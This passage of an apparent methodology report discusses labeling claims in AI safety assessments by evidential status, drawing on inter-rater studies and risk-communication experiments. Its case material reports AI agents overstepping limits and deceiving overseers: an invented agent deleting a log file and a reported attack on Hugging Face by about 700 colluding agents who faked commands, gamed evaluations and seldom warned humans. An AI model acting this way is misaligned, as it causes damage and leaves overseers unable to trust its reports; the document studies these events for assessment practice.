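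*Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern with a closely related method. Twenty-two reviewers completed ten exercises. They agreed substantially about the risk of bias in randomized trials but only slightly about the risk in observational studies, where they had to rely more on their own judgment. They also agreed only slightly on the overall grade. Berkman and colleagues called for more detailed guidance, examples and training, but didn't test whether these would help.

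*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a more encouraging result. Ten students and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by intuition and then with GRADE. Agreement for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members, though some of that gain may have come from seeing the same evidence twice. Adding a third and fourth independent rater raised agreement to 0.84 and 0.79.

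Having pairs of raters reach a consensus did not improve agreement in that study. In Berkman's exercises, pairs that had reconciled their answers agreed with other pairs at least as well as individuals agreed with each other. The case for having raters discuss their answers is therefore weaker than the case for adding independent raters.

Narrower questions seem to help too. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) broke GRADE's judgments into 30 specific questions, which two reviewers answered for each of 29 published analyses. Agreement was substantial or better for 70% of the questions. The reviewers agreed perfectly (kappa of 1) on factual questions such as whether the trials had ended on schedule, but less often than expected by chance on whether the patients and treatments in the trials were similar enough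 to those of interest. No group worked without the checklist, so the study can't show how much the checklist contributed.

Kappa can be negative, meaning agreement below chance, even when two reviewers agree on almost every analysis. If each reviewer answers "no" for just one of the 29 analyses, but not the same one, they agree on 27 of 29 (93%), and kappa is −0.04. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore publish the raw counts with it.

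### Error rates by Gene Ontology code

*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) measured how often Gene Ontology annotations with a given type of evidence code are wrong, rather than whether different assessors choose the same code. In a March 2006 database, it estimated that 49% of annotations inferred from sequence similarity contained errors, compared with 13–18% of the other curated annotations.

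They did this without checking annotations one by one. They matched genes with similar sequences and calculated what share of the matching gene's annotations also appeared on the first gene. Then they deliberately added errors at known rates and recorded how quickly this share fell. For similarity-based annotations, it started at 0.305 and fell by 0.0282 for every ten percentage points of added errors. They estimated that it would have been 0.442 if the original annotations had contained no errors. Extending the line backwards gives the error rate:

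(0.442 − 0.305) ÷ 0.282 ≈ 0.49

The weak point is the 0.442, which nobody could measure directly. Jones and colleagues estimated it with two methods that gave almost the same answer, but one method assumed that a respected database contained no errors. If the true value were 0.40, the error rate would be 34%. That is still about twice the rate for the other annotations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact error rate.

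An annotation copied from a similar gene repeats any mistake in the original, and so does any annotation later copied from it. Electronic annotations also seem less reliable. *GOChase-II* found that inconsistent annotations in 27 biological databases were strongly associated with the electronic code. So a code can give some indication of the risk of error across thousands of annotations, though the consortium is right to warn against using it to judge a single one.

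Error rates don't show whether two curators would choose the same code or which codes they would confuse. A curator may correctly record that an annotation came from sequence similarity even though the annotation is wrong.

### AI systems as labelers

All the raters in these studies were people. An AI system could label every claim in a long report at little cost, but the AI analysts in METR's Hugging Face investigation sometimes sorted material wrongly. Those analysts weren't labeling claims by their support, so their errors don't measure how well an AI labeler would do, but they are a reason to test one.

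The fairest test of an AI assessor compares its agreement with human assessors to their agreement with each other. If two people reach a kappa of 0.52 and the AI reaches about 0.50 with each of them, it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. A kappa of 0.95 between two runs of the same model shows only that the model labels claims consistently, whether or not the labels are correct.

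An AI system that reads only the finished report also can't always tell how the assessor established a claim. For example, "The agent's permissions barred it from changing other folders" could be observed or reported, depending on whether the assessor opened the settings. The AI can guess from the wording, but like a human labeler, it needs the assessor's notes and records to label the claim properly.

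### Measuring agreement in an AI assessment

The simplest check is to have a second person label a sample of the claims. The sample should include every claim that the main conclusion depends on, plus a random selection of the rest. The assessor should calculate kappa from the random selection alone, because only that part gives a fair estimate of agreement across the report. Thirty claims are enough to find an unclear rule but too few to measure agreement precisely. With that many, the interval around a kappa of 0.52 would run from about 0.25 to 0.78.

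Both people should write down their labels before they discuss them. Otherwise the more senior or confident person may decide the label for both, which would inflate the agreement rate.

They also need written rules for difficult cases. The results for GRADE suggest that people agree best when a rule tells them what to look for, and worst when they have to judge how much evidence is enough. Among the four labels, the boundary between "inferred" and "hypothesized" will therefore probably cause the most trouble. Four labels make six pairs, so six boundary cases cover them all. For the invented incident, they might be:

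| Pair | Boundary case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Observed or reported | The company sends a screenshot of the permission settings | What the screenshot shows is observed. That these settings applied during the run is reported. |
| Observed or inferred | The transcript shows the tests finishing without failures | The test result is observed. That the agent's repair works in general is inferred. |
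| Observed or hypothesized | The agent's last message says it removed leftover files | The message is observed. That the agent mistook the log for a leftover file is hypothesized. |
| Reported or inferred | The company gives the number of log files before and after the run, and the assessor subtracts | The two counts are reported. The number of missing files is inferred, with reported premises. |
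| Reported or hypothesized | An engineer says the agent was probably freeing disk space | That the engineer thinks so is reported. The motive is hypothesized. |
| Inferred or hypothesized | The disk was 97% full | The motive is hypothesized. It would be inferred if the agent had checked the free space first and stopped deleting files once there was enough. |

Whenever two people disagree on a label for a reason the table doesn't cover, assessors should add that case to the table and recheck earlier labels against the new rule. They should also measure the agreement rate again on new claims, because the rate on the claims that prompted the rule will be too high.

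The published report should give the agreement rate from before any discussion, along with the most common type of disagreement. For a report with the counts in pattern A, two or three sentences are enough:

> A second assessor independently labeled a random sample of 100 claims, using our notes and records. We agreed on 70 (kappa 0.52), and 20 of the 30 disagreements were between "reported" and "inferred". We settled 26 of the 30 by discussion and have marked the other four in the text.

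## Whether labels improve readers' decisions

Even labels that assessors agree on may not help readers, who may ignore them or overreact to them. There seems to be no published experiment on whether labeling individual claims in AI safety assessments improves readers' decisions. The available evidence comes from analogous experiments on source grades, ratings of evidence quality and stated uncertainty.

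Most of those experiments don't measure the quality of decisions either. Studies of labels can measure four different outcomes. In the invented incident, suppose the assessor labels the claim "the company restored the log file within an hour" as reported:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding | A regulator can explain that the assessor did not check the restoration |
| Trust | The regulator finds the claim, or the assessor, more or less trustworthy |
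| Change of belief | The regulator lowers their estimate that the company restored the file from 95% to 80% |
| Quality of decision | The regulator asks for the backup log before closing the case, and was right to ask |

Only measuring the quality of decisions shows directly whether labels improve readers' decisions. A reader can understand a label perfectly and still make the same choice as without it, and lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high.

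The closest work on AI looks at the format of whole documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents AI test results with warnings, for example that two scores come from different setups. Interviewees generally liked the cards, but a systematic usability test was only planned. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and ordinary people compared a short card about an AI system with a report and rated the card easier to use, though some found it too simple for complex decisions. The study also measured the quality of participants' work, but it doesn't show whether they were right to recommend or reject the system, because that choice was left to them.

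### When a label changes a decision

Suppose a company must choose between releasing an AI agent now and delaying the release to fix its monitoring. The delay would cost $5 million and prevent a failure that would cost $100 million. If *p* is the chance of failure without the fix, releasing now has an expected cost of *p* × $100 million, so delaying is cheaper when *p* is above 5%.

Suppose a failure would cause a loss of 100 and delaying the release a loss of 5. An assessor reports that the agent cannot switch off its monitoring. The manager deciding on release doesn't know what this is based on, puts the chance of failure at 10%, and delays. If a label shows that the assessor watched the agent try many times without success, the manager might lower the estimate to 2%. Releasing now has an expected loss of 2, so the manager releases the agent and reduces the expected loss by 3.

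For a riskier agent, a similar label lowers the manager's estimate from 30% to 15%. This is a change of 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for the first agent, but the manager delays at either estimate. A study that measured only changes in belief would rate the first agent's label as weaker, even though it was more useful.

The average value of labels also depends on those that reveal a higher risk. Suppose half of such claims turn out to be observed, with a 2% chance of failure, and half only reported, with an 18% chance. Without labels, the manager sees an average risk of 10% and always delays, for a loss of 5. With labels, the manager releases in half the cases and delays in the other half, for an average loss of (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5. The labels therefore reduce the average loss by 1.5 per decision. If labels instead split a 30% risk into 15% and 45%, they don't reduce the loss, because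 the manager delays in both cases.

A wrong label can cost more than a right one saves. If the assessor mistakenly labeled a company statement as observed and the risk is really still 10%, releasing the agent has an expected cost of 10 instead of 5. If *q* is the probability that the label is right, the expected cost of following it is:

2*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 8*q*

This is below 5 only if *q* is above 62.5%. Labels that different assessors can't apply consistently may therefore be worse than none.

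The threshold also depends on what a delay achieves. If the fix would prevent only half of failures, delaying would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 10%. Assessors usually don't know these costs, so they can't predict which labels will matter to a particular reader.

### Source grades in intelligence

Intelligence analysts often receive information with Admiralty Code grades attached. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts gave less stable answers about a piece of information when its two grades conflicted, as in A5 or E1. In a follow-up experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts saw various pairs of grades and judged how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

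Both grades had similarly large effects, but analysts weighed them differently depending on the question. They rated confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1) as more likely to be accurate than improbable information from an excellent source (A5), by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy. A further 175 members of the public also found the A5 information more trustworthy, but did not clearly rate either as more accurate.

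Readers might likewise distrust an AI company's statement because of who made it, even after an outside record has confirmed it. The assessor should then replace "reported" with the status that the record supports, instead of keeping the label and adding the confirmation further down.

In the follow-up, which used a different scoring rule, analysts' answers were least stable when the grades matched, so it did not confirm that conflicting grades make answers less stable. The US Army captains who had put probabilities on the code's grades were also inconsistent. When they chose which of two graded reports was more likely to be true, their own probabilities did not support their choice in about a third of cases.

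The 74 analysts saw grades but not the information itself, which probably made the grades more influential than they would be in a full report. The analysts said only whether they would use the information, so nobody could check whether those decisions would have been right.

### Evidence ratings in public health

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, tested a label on a real claim. In two experiments, 2,140 US adults saw a graphic stating that eye protection reduced the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence as low and others as high. In the second experiment, with 1,191 people, a third version had no rating. These are the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

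| | Rated low | No rating | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it in busy places | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Compared with no rating, a low rating slightly reduced trust (by 0.25 standard deviations) and perceived effectiveness (by 0.19), while a high rating made no clear difference. The original graphic in *The Lancet* had rated the evidence as low, so people who saw no rating trusted it more than they should have.

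The effect on intentions is less certain. In the first experiment, people who saw the low rating were less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw the high one (3.47 versus 3.85), but the differences in the second experiment could be due to chance. Neither experiment could show who chose well, because wearing eye protection may be sensible even if the evidence for it is weak.

GRADE's summary tables put a certainty rating beside the estimated effect on each outcome. Schneider and colleagues note that earlier studies had compared formats for such tables, but few had looked at how people react to the rating itself. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, tested GRADE's wording outside a table. They analyzed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read a summary of a trial of wearing glasses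 to prevent COVID-19. Versions of the summary described the evidence's uncertainty in GRADE's wording, in plain language, or not at all.

| Share who understood how uncertain the benefit was | No statement | GRADE wording | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |

Across both countries, plain language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.88), but the effect of GRADE's wording was unclear. Assessors should probably write "the company told us, and we did not check" at least once before relying on the word "reported".

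Some versions also gave a margin of error, which made plain language less effective. Readers tended to call the evidence "very unsure", which overstated the uncertainty. Only 27% of people who saw the margin of error interpreted it correctly. In the US trial, 36% of people who saw neither kind of uncertainty said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases, compared with about 15% of those who saw both. That is a large drop, but Holst and colleagues excluded a quarter of the US participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks.

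### Stated uncertainty and trust

Assessors may fear that readers will stop trusting them if they admit how little they could check. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a similar fear about statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The pooled effects, in standard deviations compared with the figure alone, were:

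| | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the figure | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced readers' trust in the figure and barely reduced their trust in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both by more. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

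van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered it slightly more uncertain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and also found that a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source.

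Readers can react in opposite ways to stated uncertainty. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An assessor who states uncertainty should therefore expect a few readers to trust the assessment less.

A report can keep readers' trust without informing them. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' online experiments, readers noticed that a figure was uncertain, but halving or doubling the stated uncertainty did not clearly change how uncertain they thought the figure was.

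### Definitions that readers don't use

Many reports define their terms once and assume readers will remember or look them up. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, does this with probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what range of probabilities its authors meant. One group had no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. An answer counted as consistent only if the whole range was within the IPCC's definition.

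| Term | IPCC definition | Consistent without the table | Consistent with the table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This was a strict test, but the table wasn't enough. "Observed" and "reported" may be easier to remember than ranges of percentages, but their ordinary meanings differ from an assessor's. Many readers would take "reported" to mean that a newspaper had covered something.

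Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", works better. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarizes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. When the numbers were included, people's interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions more closely and varied less. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as intended without the numbers and 40% with them. Most people still got them wrong, usually by choosing probabilities too close to 50%.

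Defining terms as people ordinarily use them also helps. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already give the words. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. Word choice matters too. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied terms such as "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends over positive ones such as "a small probability". An assessor could write "there is a small chance (under 5%) that the company lost records" instead of "it is unlikely that the company lost records".

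### Percentages and risky choices

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) came closer to measuring decisions. It tested whether percentages make weak evidence look solid and encourage officials to take risks. US national security officials and people recruited online read invented plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some read the chances in words, such as "likely", and others as percentages, such as 65%. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

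Percentages tended to make people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage plan, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Each difference is just under half a standard deviation. Among another 208 officials, who read all three plans, overall support for acting was 0.10 lower with percentages, which could be chance. It was 0.45 lower among people recruited online, which was very unlikely to be chance.

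More caution isn't necessarily better, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. In the release example, a reader who becomes more willing to wait makes a better choice if the chance of failure is 8% and a worse one if it is 2%. The invented plans had no correct answer, so nobody knows whether the officials who read percentages chose better.

### Unlabeled claims can look verified

If an assessor labels only the doubtful claims, readers may assume that the rest are solid. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some fake news headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Their two experiments had 6,739 US participants, according to MIT News. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no quality rating likewise reacted much as if the evidence were good.

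This assumption is partly reasonable. Suppose an assessor checked only 50 of the 100 claims in a report. If the assessor labels 40 of the unchecked claims as reported, only 10 of the 60 unlabeled claims are unchecked (17%), so a missing label is good evidence that the assessor checked the claim. If the assessor labels only 10 of them, then 40 of the 90 unlabeled claims are unchecked (44%), and readers can't tell how many unchecked claims were left unlabeled.

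A note at the start of the report probably won't prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted even after participants had read an explanation of the labeling policy. MIT News reports that adding "Verified" tags to true headlines, as well as labeling false ones, eliminated the effect.

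Assessors should therefore label every claim that the main conclusion depends on, including claims about what they observed. They can label a whole passage of background material at once: "The company supplied the information in this section, and we did not check it."

### Readers may dismiss inferred claims

"Inferred" can sound like "unproven", even though some inferences are close to certain. Nobody seems to have tested how readers react to this word, but research on labels for AI-generated images gives reason for caution. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested whether people judge a claim by the label on its picture, using true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes how people can use such labels to judge the claims as well as the images, becoming more skeptical of true claims whose images had an AI label and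 more receptive to false claims with human-made images.

Readers can also take a label to mean more than it does. *Unspectacular Feed* mentions research that linked readers' distrust of AI-labeled headlines to their assumption that AI had done everything. Similarly, a reader might take "inferred, with a reported premise" to mean that the entire argument relies on the company's word, even if the assessor checked every other premise.

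The contrast between labels may make this worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb host profiles. They trusted profiles less when they believed AI had written them, but only if they thought the set mixed AI and human writing. Readers may similarly trust an "inferred" claim less in a table where most rows are "observed" than they would if they saw it alone.

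Labels can make readers doubt a claim without changing what they do. *Unspectacular Feed* summarizes a study in which labels about how a post was made reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a high-quality sample of UK adults, found that an AI label had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. Status labels also describe how a claim came about, so they might make readers more skeptical without leading them to ask for better evidence.

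The best protection is to give the reason and the confidence along with the status. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants said they relied on the underlying evidence more often than on any other kind of information, including the AI's verdict and its stated certainty. They often complained that the evidence came without sources. For the deleted log file, the assessor could write:

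> We infer that the permissions the company described were not in force for this command, because they would have blocked it. We are almost certain of this.

### Numbers can make guesses look precise

Evidence is mixed on whether numbers mislead readers. Friedman and colleagues found that percentages made people more careful. In *Show me the evidence*, however, some participants gave more credit to evidence that included statistics, although they could not know where the statistics came from.

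The evidence is clearer that numbers affect the people who write them. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials and online participants to estimate the chances that statements were true, for example that Russia's economy grew in 2014. People who answered with percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. This is possibly because someone who wants to leave a little room for doubt might write 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

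An overly precise number can cause a bad decision. If an assessor's evidence supports any chance of failure from 1% to 8% but the assessor writes 2%, the manager in the release example will release the agent. A manager who saw the full range, which includes the 5% threshold, might pay for another test first.

Assessors should therefore give a range and state whether they calculated it or judged it. If they have no basis for a number, as with the agent's motive for deleting the log, they shouldn't give one. Training may also help. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

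### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test claim labels using past incidents in which later evidence revealed what had happened. They would write four versions of the same assessment: one without labels, one with labels only on doubtful claims, one with labels on all important claims, and one that also states confidence. They would randomly assign these versions to regulators, company managers and other likely readers. Each reader would choose whether to release the system, delay it or ask for a particular record, with the costs stated in advance.

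Scoring these choices by their outcomes would be unfair, because a manager who releases an agent with a 10% risk of failure will see no failure nine times out of ten. It would be better to score the expected loss from each choice, or whether the reader asked for the record that turned out to matter.

If 60% of readers choose well without labels and 70% do with them, researchers would need about 350 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few regulators work on advanced AI, so each would probably have to judge several cases. Some of those cases should contain wrong labels, because real assessors will make mistakes and readers who follow every label would otherwise look like the best decision-makers.

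## Keeping the labels when findings are quoted, summarized or revised

Most people who hear about an assessment never open it. They read a summary, a news story or an AI-written digest, and whoever wrote it had to leave things out. Labels are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. In the invented incident, the finding about lost records might change like this:

| Document | Wording | What disappeared |
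|---|---|---|
| Full report | "The company told us it restored the log. We did not check. If the copy was complete, no records were lost." | Nothing |
| Executive summary | "We found no evidence that records were lost." | The company as the source, and the condition |
| Developer's system card | "External assessors confirmed that no records were lost." | The difference between finding no evidence of a loss and ruling one out |
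| News story | "The agent's mistake did no damage, an independent review found." | The limit to records, and any doubt that it was a mistake |
| AI-written digest | "Mistakes by AI agents do little damage." | The limit to one incident |

Each writer changed only a few words, but together they turned an unchecked company statement into a general claim about AI agents. The executive summary is the only summary the assessor controls, and it is probably the worst place to lose a label, since the later writers may read nothing else.

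### Exaggeration in press releases and AI summaries

There seems to be no study of how often coverage of AI assessments omits their status labels. The closest evidence comes from health research, where university press releases work much like executive summaries.

Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal paper.

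| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 10% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 18% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press release. If every release leads to the same number of news stories, then out of 100 stories, 33 follow a release with an exaggerated causal claim, and about 27 of those repeat the exaggeration. The other 67 follow a release without one, and about 7 of them exaggerate. So roughly 80% of the exaggerated stories (27 of 34) followed an exaggerated release.

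This study was observational, so the link may exist only because some findings tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate them. Adams and colleagues (2019) tested the link in a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. For some releases, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they proposed an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. For a third group, they proposed both changes.

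Among the resulting 2,257 news stories, 56% of headlines matched the evidence when the trial had assigned the press release a matching headline, compared with 52% otherwise. The gap was small partly because many releases didn't end up with the wording assigned to them. When releases are grouped by the wording they actually used, the figures are 60% and 32%, but that comparison isn't randomized. Only about 20% of stories included an explicit caveat even when the release did. Careful releases got about as much coverage as the others.

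For an assessor, this suggests putting the caution into the claim itself. Journalists dropped a separate caveat about four times out of five.

AI-written digests have a similar problem. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that dropped limits on whom a result applied to, restated a past result as a present-tense generalization, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, "the drug helped patients in this trial" might become "the drug helps patients".

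When told to be accurate, three of the models (DeepSeek, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) still overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralization more common. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by people (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). All ten models are now old, so current ones may do much better or worse. An assessor can check with little effort by having a few current models summarize a draft report and counting how many labels the summaries keep.

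### How the Hugging Face findings changed

METR had dropped most of the label from its finding about why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face before journalists repeated it. In the body of its report, METR says that AI analysts tagged the motives of 100 agents and that METR had no time to inspect the results carefully. The report's opening summary says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in the scorer. In the summary thread, METR wrote "We analyzed agents' reasons for joining" and gave the most common one, without mentioning the AI analysts or the sample of 100.

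METR and its partner Redwood Research then told Fortune what "the main reason" was, without a hedge such as "seemed". The resulting article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), said that METR had studied the agents' rationale "by reviewing their chain-of-thought logs". Readers would probably think that people had read the logs of 700 agents, and the thread contained nothing to correct that impression.

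The finding about warning humans also began to lose its label inside the report. It rests on an AI classifier that found only three to six real examples of agents considering an alert, and none of those agents sent one. But in the heading for this passage, METR says without qualification that agents did not attempt to notify humans.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that "investigators" found "only a handful" of agents that had considered alerting OpenAI about the rogue coordination. This wording leaves out the classifier and narrows the claim. METR had searched for agents that considered telling any human about any unwanted activity, and one of its examples was an agent that wondered whether to report exposed credentials. Axios warns at the end of the article that the AI investigators were unreliable, but someone who copies only this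 item will leave out the warning.

Platformer kept the label by writing that METR's "classifier sweep found three to six examples", which suggests that a popular column can include this detail. However, the sentence before it describes the agents' "near-total aversion" to alerting a human, which turns a shortage of examples into a claim about what the agents wanted. The shortage is also uncertain, because an earlier AI search for deception missed the faked commands that METR later found in the transcripts.

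At least one paraphrase was later presented as a quotation. METR used curly braces to mark its paraphrase of the reasoning of an agent that decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. Axios quoted the words "huge ethical risks" from this paraphrase as the agent's reason. The next item in the article quotes an agent's raw reasoning with the same punctuation, so readers can't tell that METR may have chosen the words in the first quotation but not the second. In a forum discussion, a commenter listed "Oh no" among examples of the agents' emotional language, although it appears only in a paraphrase. Another commenter copied a paraphrased passage with its braces intact, so the notation can survive if people copy the whole passage.

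Axios also combined two cases in one sentence, which reads as if an agent had been asked to accept "permadeath" while a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds". Both phrases are genuine, but METR describes these as separate cases involving different experiments.

Numbers changed in several ways. The examples below come from METR's own summary, the articles by Forlini and Axios, CPO Magazine's *Forensic Investigation Finds Over a Thousand OpenAI Agents Collaborated* and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

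| METR's figure | Later version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 1,200 agents on the board | "1,200 agents" (Forlini) | The estimate looks like a count |
| Roughly 1,200 agents on the board | "Exactly 1,206" (CPO Magazine) | The estimate gained precision |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | "a total of 70,000 messages" (Forlini) | Files became messages, and a minimum became a total |
| Roughly 700 agents in the attack or activities that clearly served it | Roughly 700 that "directly attacked" (Washington Examiner) | The category became narrower |
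| At least 96 transcripts with faked commands | "Roughly 7%" of transcripts (METR's summary, and Axios) | A minimum became an estimate |

Dropping "roughly" before 1,200 does little harm. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* omits it from the headline but includes it in the article, which is a reasonable compromise. METR itself omitted it before "700" in its opening summary. CPO Magazine's "exactly 1,206" is worse because it suggests that the count is certain. The magazine doesn't explain where the figure came from. It may be from one of METR's charts, but METR's text gives only the rounded number.

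The Washington Examiner kept every "roughly" and "about", but it added the word "directly", which changed the meaning more than dropping a qualifier would have. METR's count also included agents doing things like searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials. The 7% figure is probably too low, since METR's search missed at least one agent known to have faked commands.

The developer's report can also look like independent confirmation of an external assessment when it draws on that assessment. The Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's own evaluation didn't give a number of attackers, but that the company called METR's figure accurate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis, so a claim in both reports may have only one source.

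A writer can also give one label for a whole article. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), announced a default of trusting METR's report instead of constantly repeating "METR reports that". This is honest and makes the post easier to read, but an item shared on its own loses the label. One item mentions "the 533 agents active on the board during the attack". Someone who sees just that number isn't told that it comes from METR's report, or that it covers only the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, which METR explains in a footnote.

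### Wording that survives copying

A label is safest when it is part of the sentence's grammar, because removing it then takes effort. "The company told us that it restored the file" is more likely to keep its label when quoted than "The company restored the file" with a caveat two sentences later. Assessors can test each headline finding by showing it on its own to someone who hasn't read the report and asking who checked the claim. If that person can't tell, the sentence needs rewriting.

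This doesn't have to make sentences longer. METR's heading about notifying humans could have been:

> Our AI search found 3–6 agents that considered alerting humans and none that did

This version is about as long as the original, and a journalist who copies it also copies the method. It stays in the past tense and gives a number, so a summarizer would have to change more of it to turn it into a general claim about AI agents.

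Each headline finding should also have a one-line basis directly beside it, as METR gave for its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. For example:

> According to the company, it restored the log file within an hour.
> *Basis: one written answer from the company, which we did not check.*

The trial of press releases suggests that many writers will drop the second line, so it can't replace the label in the first. The second line still helps a careful journalist judge how far to trust the finding. The assessor can also ask the developer to agree, before the work starts, that if the system card includes a finding, it will include the basis too.

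Pictures can also lose their labels when they are shared without their captions. METR's opening illustration shows an agent finding the message board and joining the attack, with three pieces of reasoning along the way. According to the caption, these came from three different agents. Without the caption, the picture would seem to show one agent's train of thought, so writing "three different agents" inside the picture would have been safer.

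The last protection is a stable identifier, a short code such as C4 that stays with a claim through every version of the report. Page and footnote numbers won't do, because they move whenever the assessor adds or deletes text. A few rules keep the codes reliable:

- The code stays the same if the wording, status or confidence changes.
- The assessor never gives an old code to a new claim.
- If a claim splits in two, each part gets a new code, and the entry for the old code points to both.
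- A citation includes the version, as in "C4, version 1".

A news site can leave the codes out, but if it keeps them, a reader can look up the claim's current status in seconds. The assessor can also partly check AI-written digests by telling the model to keep the codes, then using a simple program to find sentences where "reported" or "inferred" has disappeared. A person still has to check whether the rest of the sentence matches the claim.

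### Revising a label in public

Assessors sometimes have to change a label after people have quoted it. If they overwrite the old text, accurate quotations will look invented, and readers won't know whether the assessors learned something new or just rephrased. METR avoided this by publishing both of its reviews of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who had relied on the first could still compare it with the second.

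Readers can compare the old and new versions if both are kept, but few will read two long documents line by line. The new version should therefore begin with a summary of the new evidence and the conclusions it changed.

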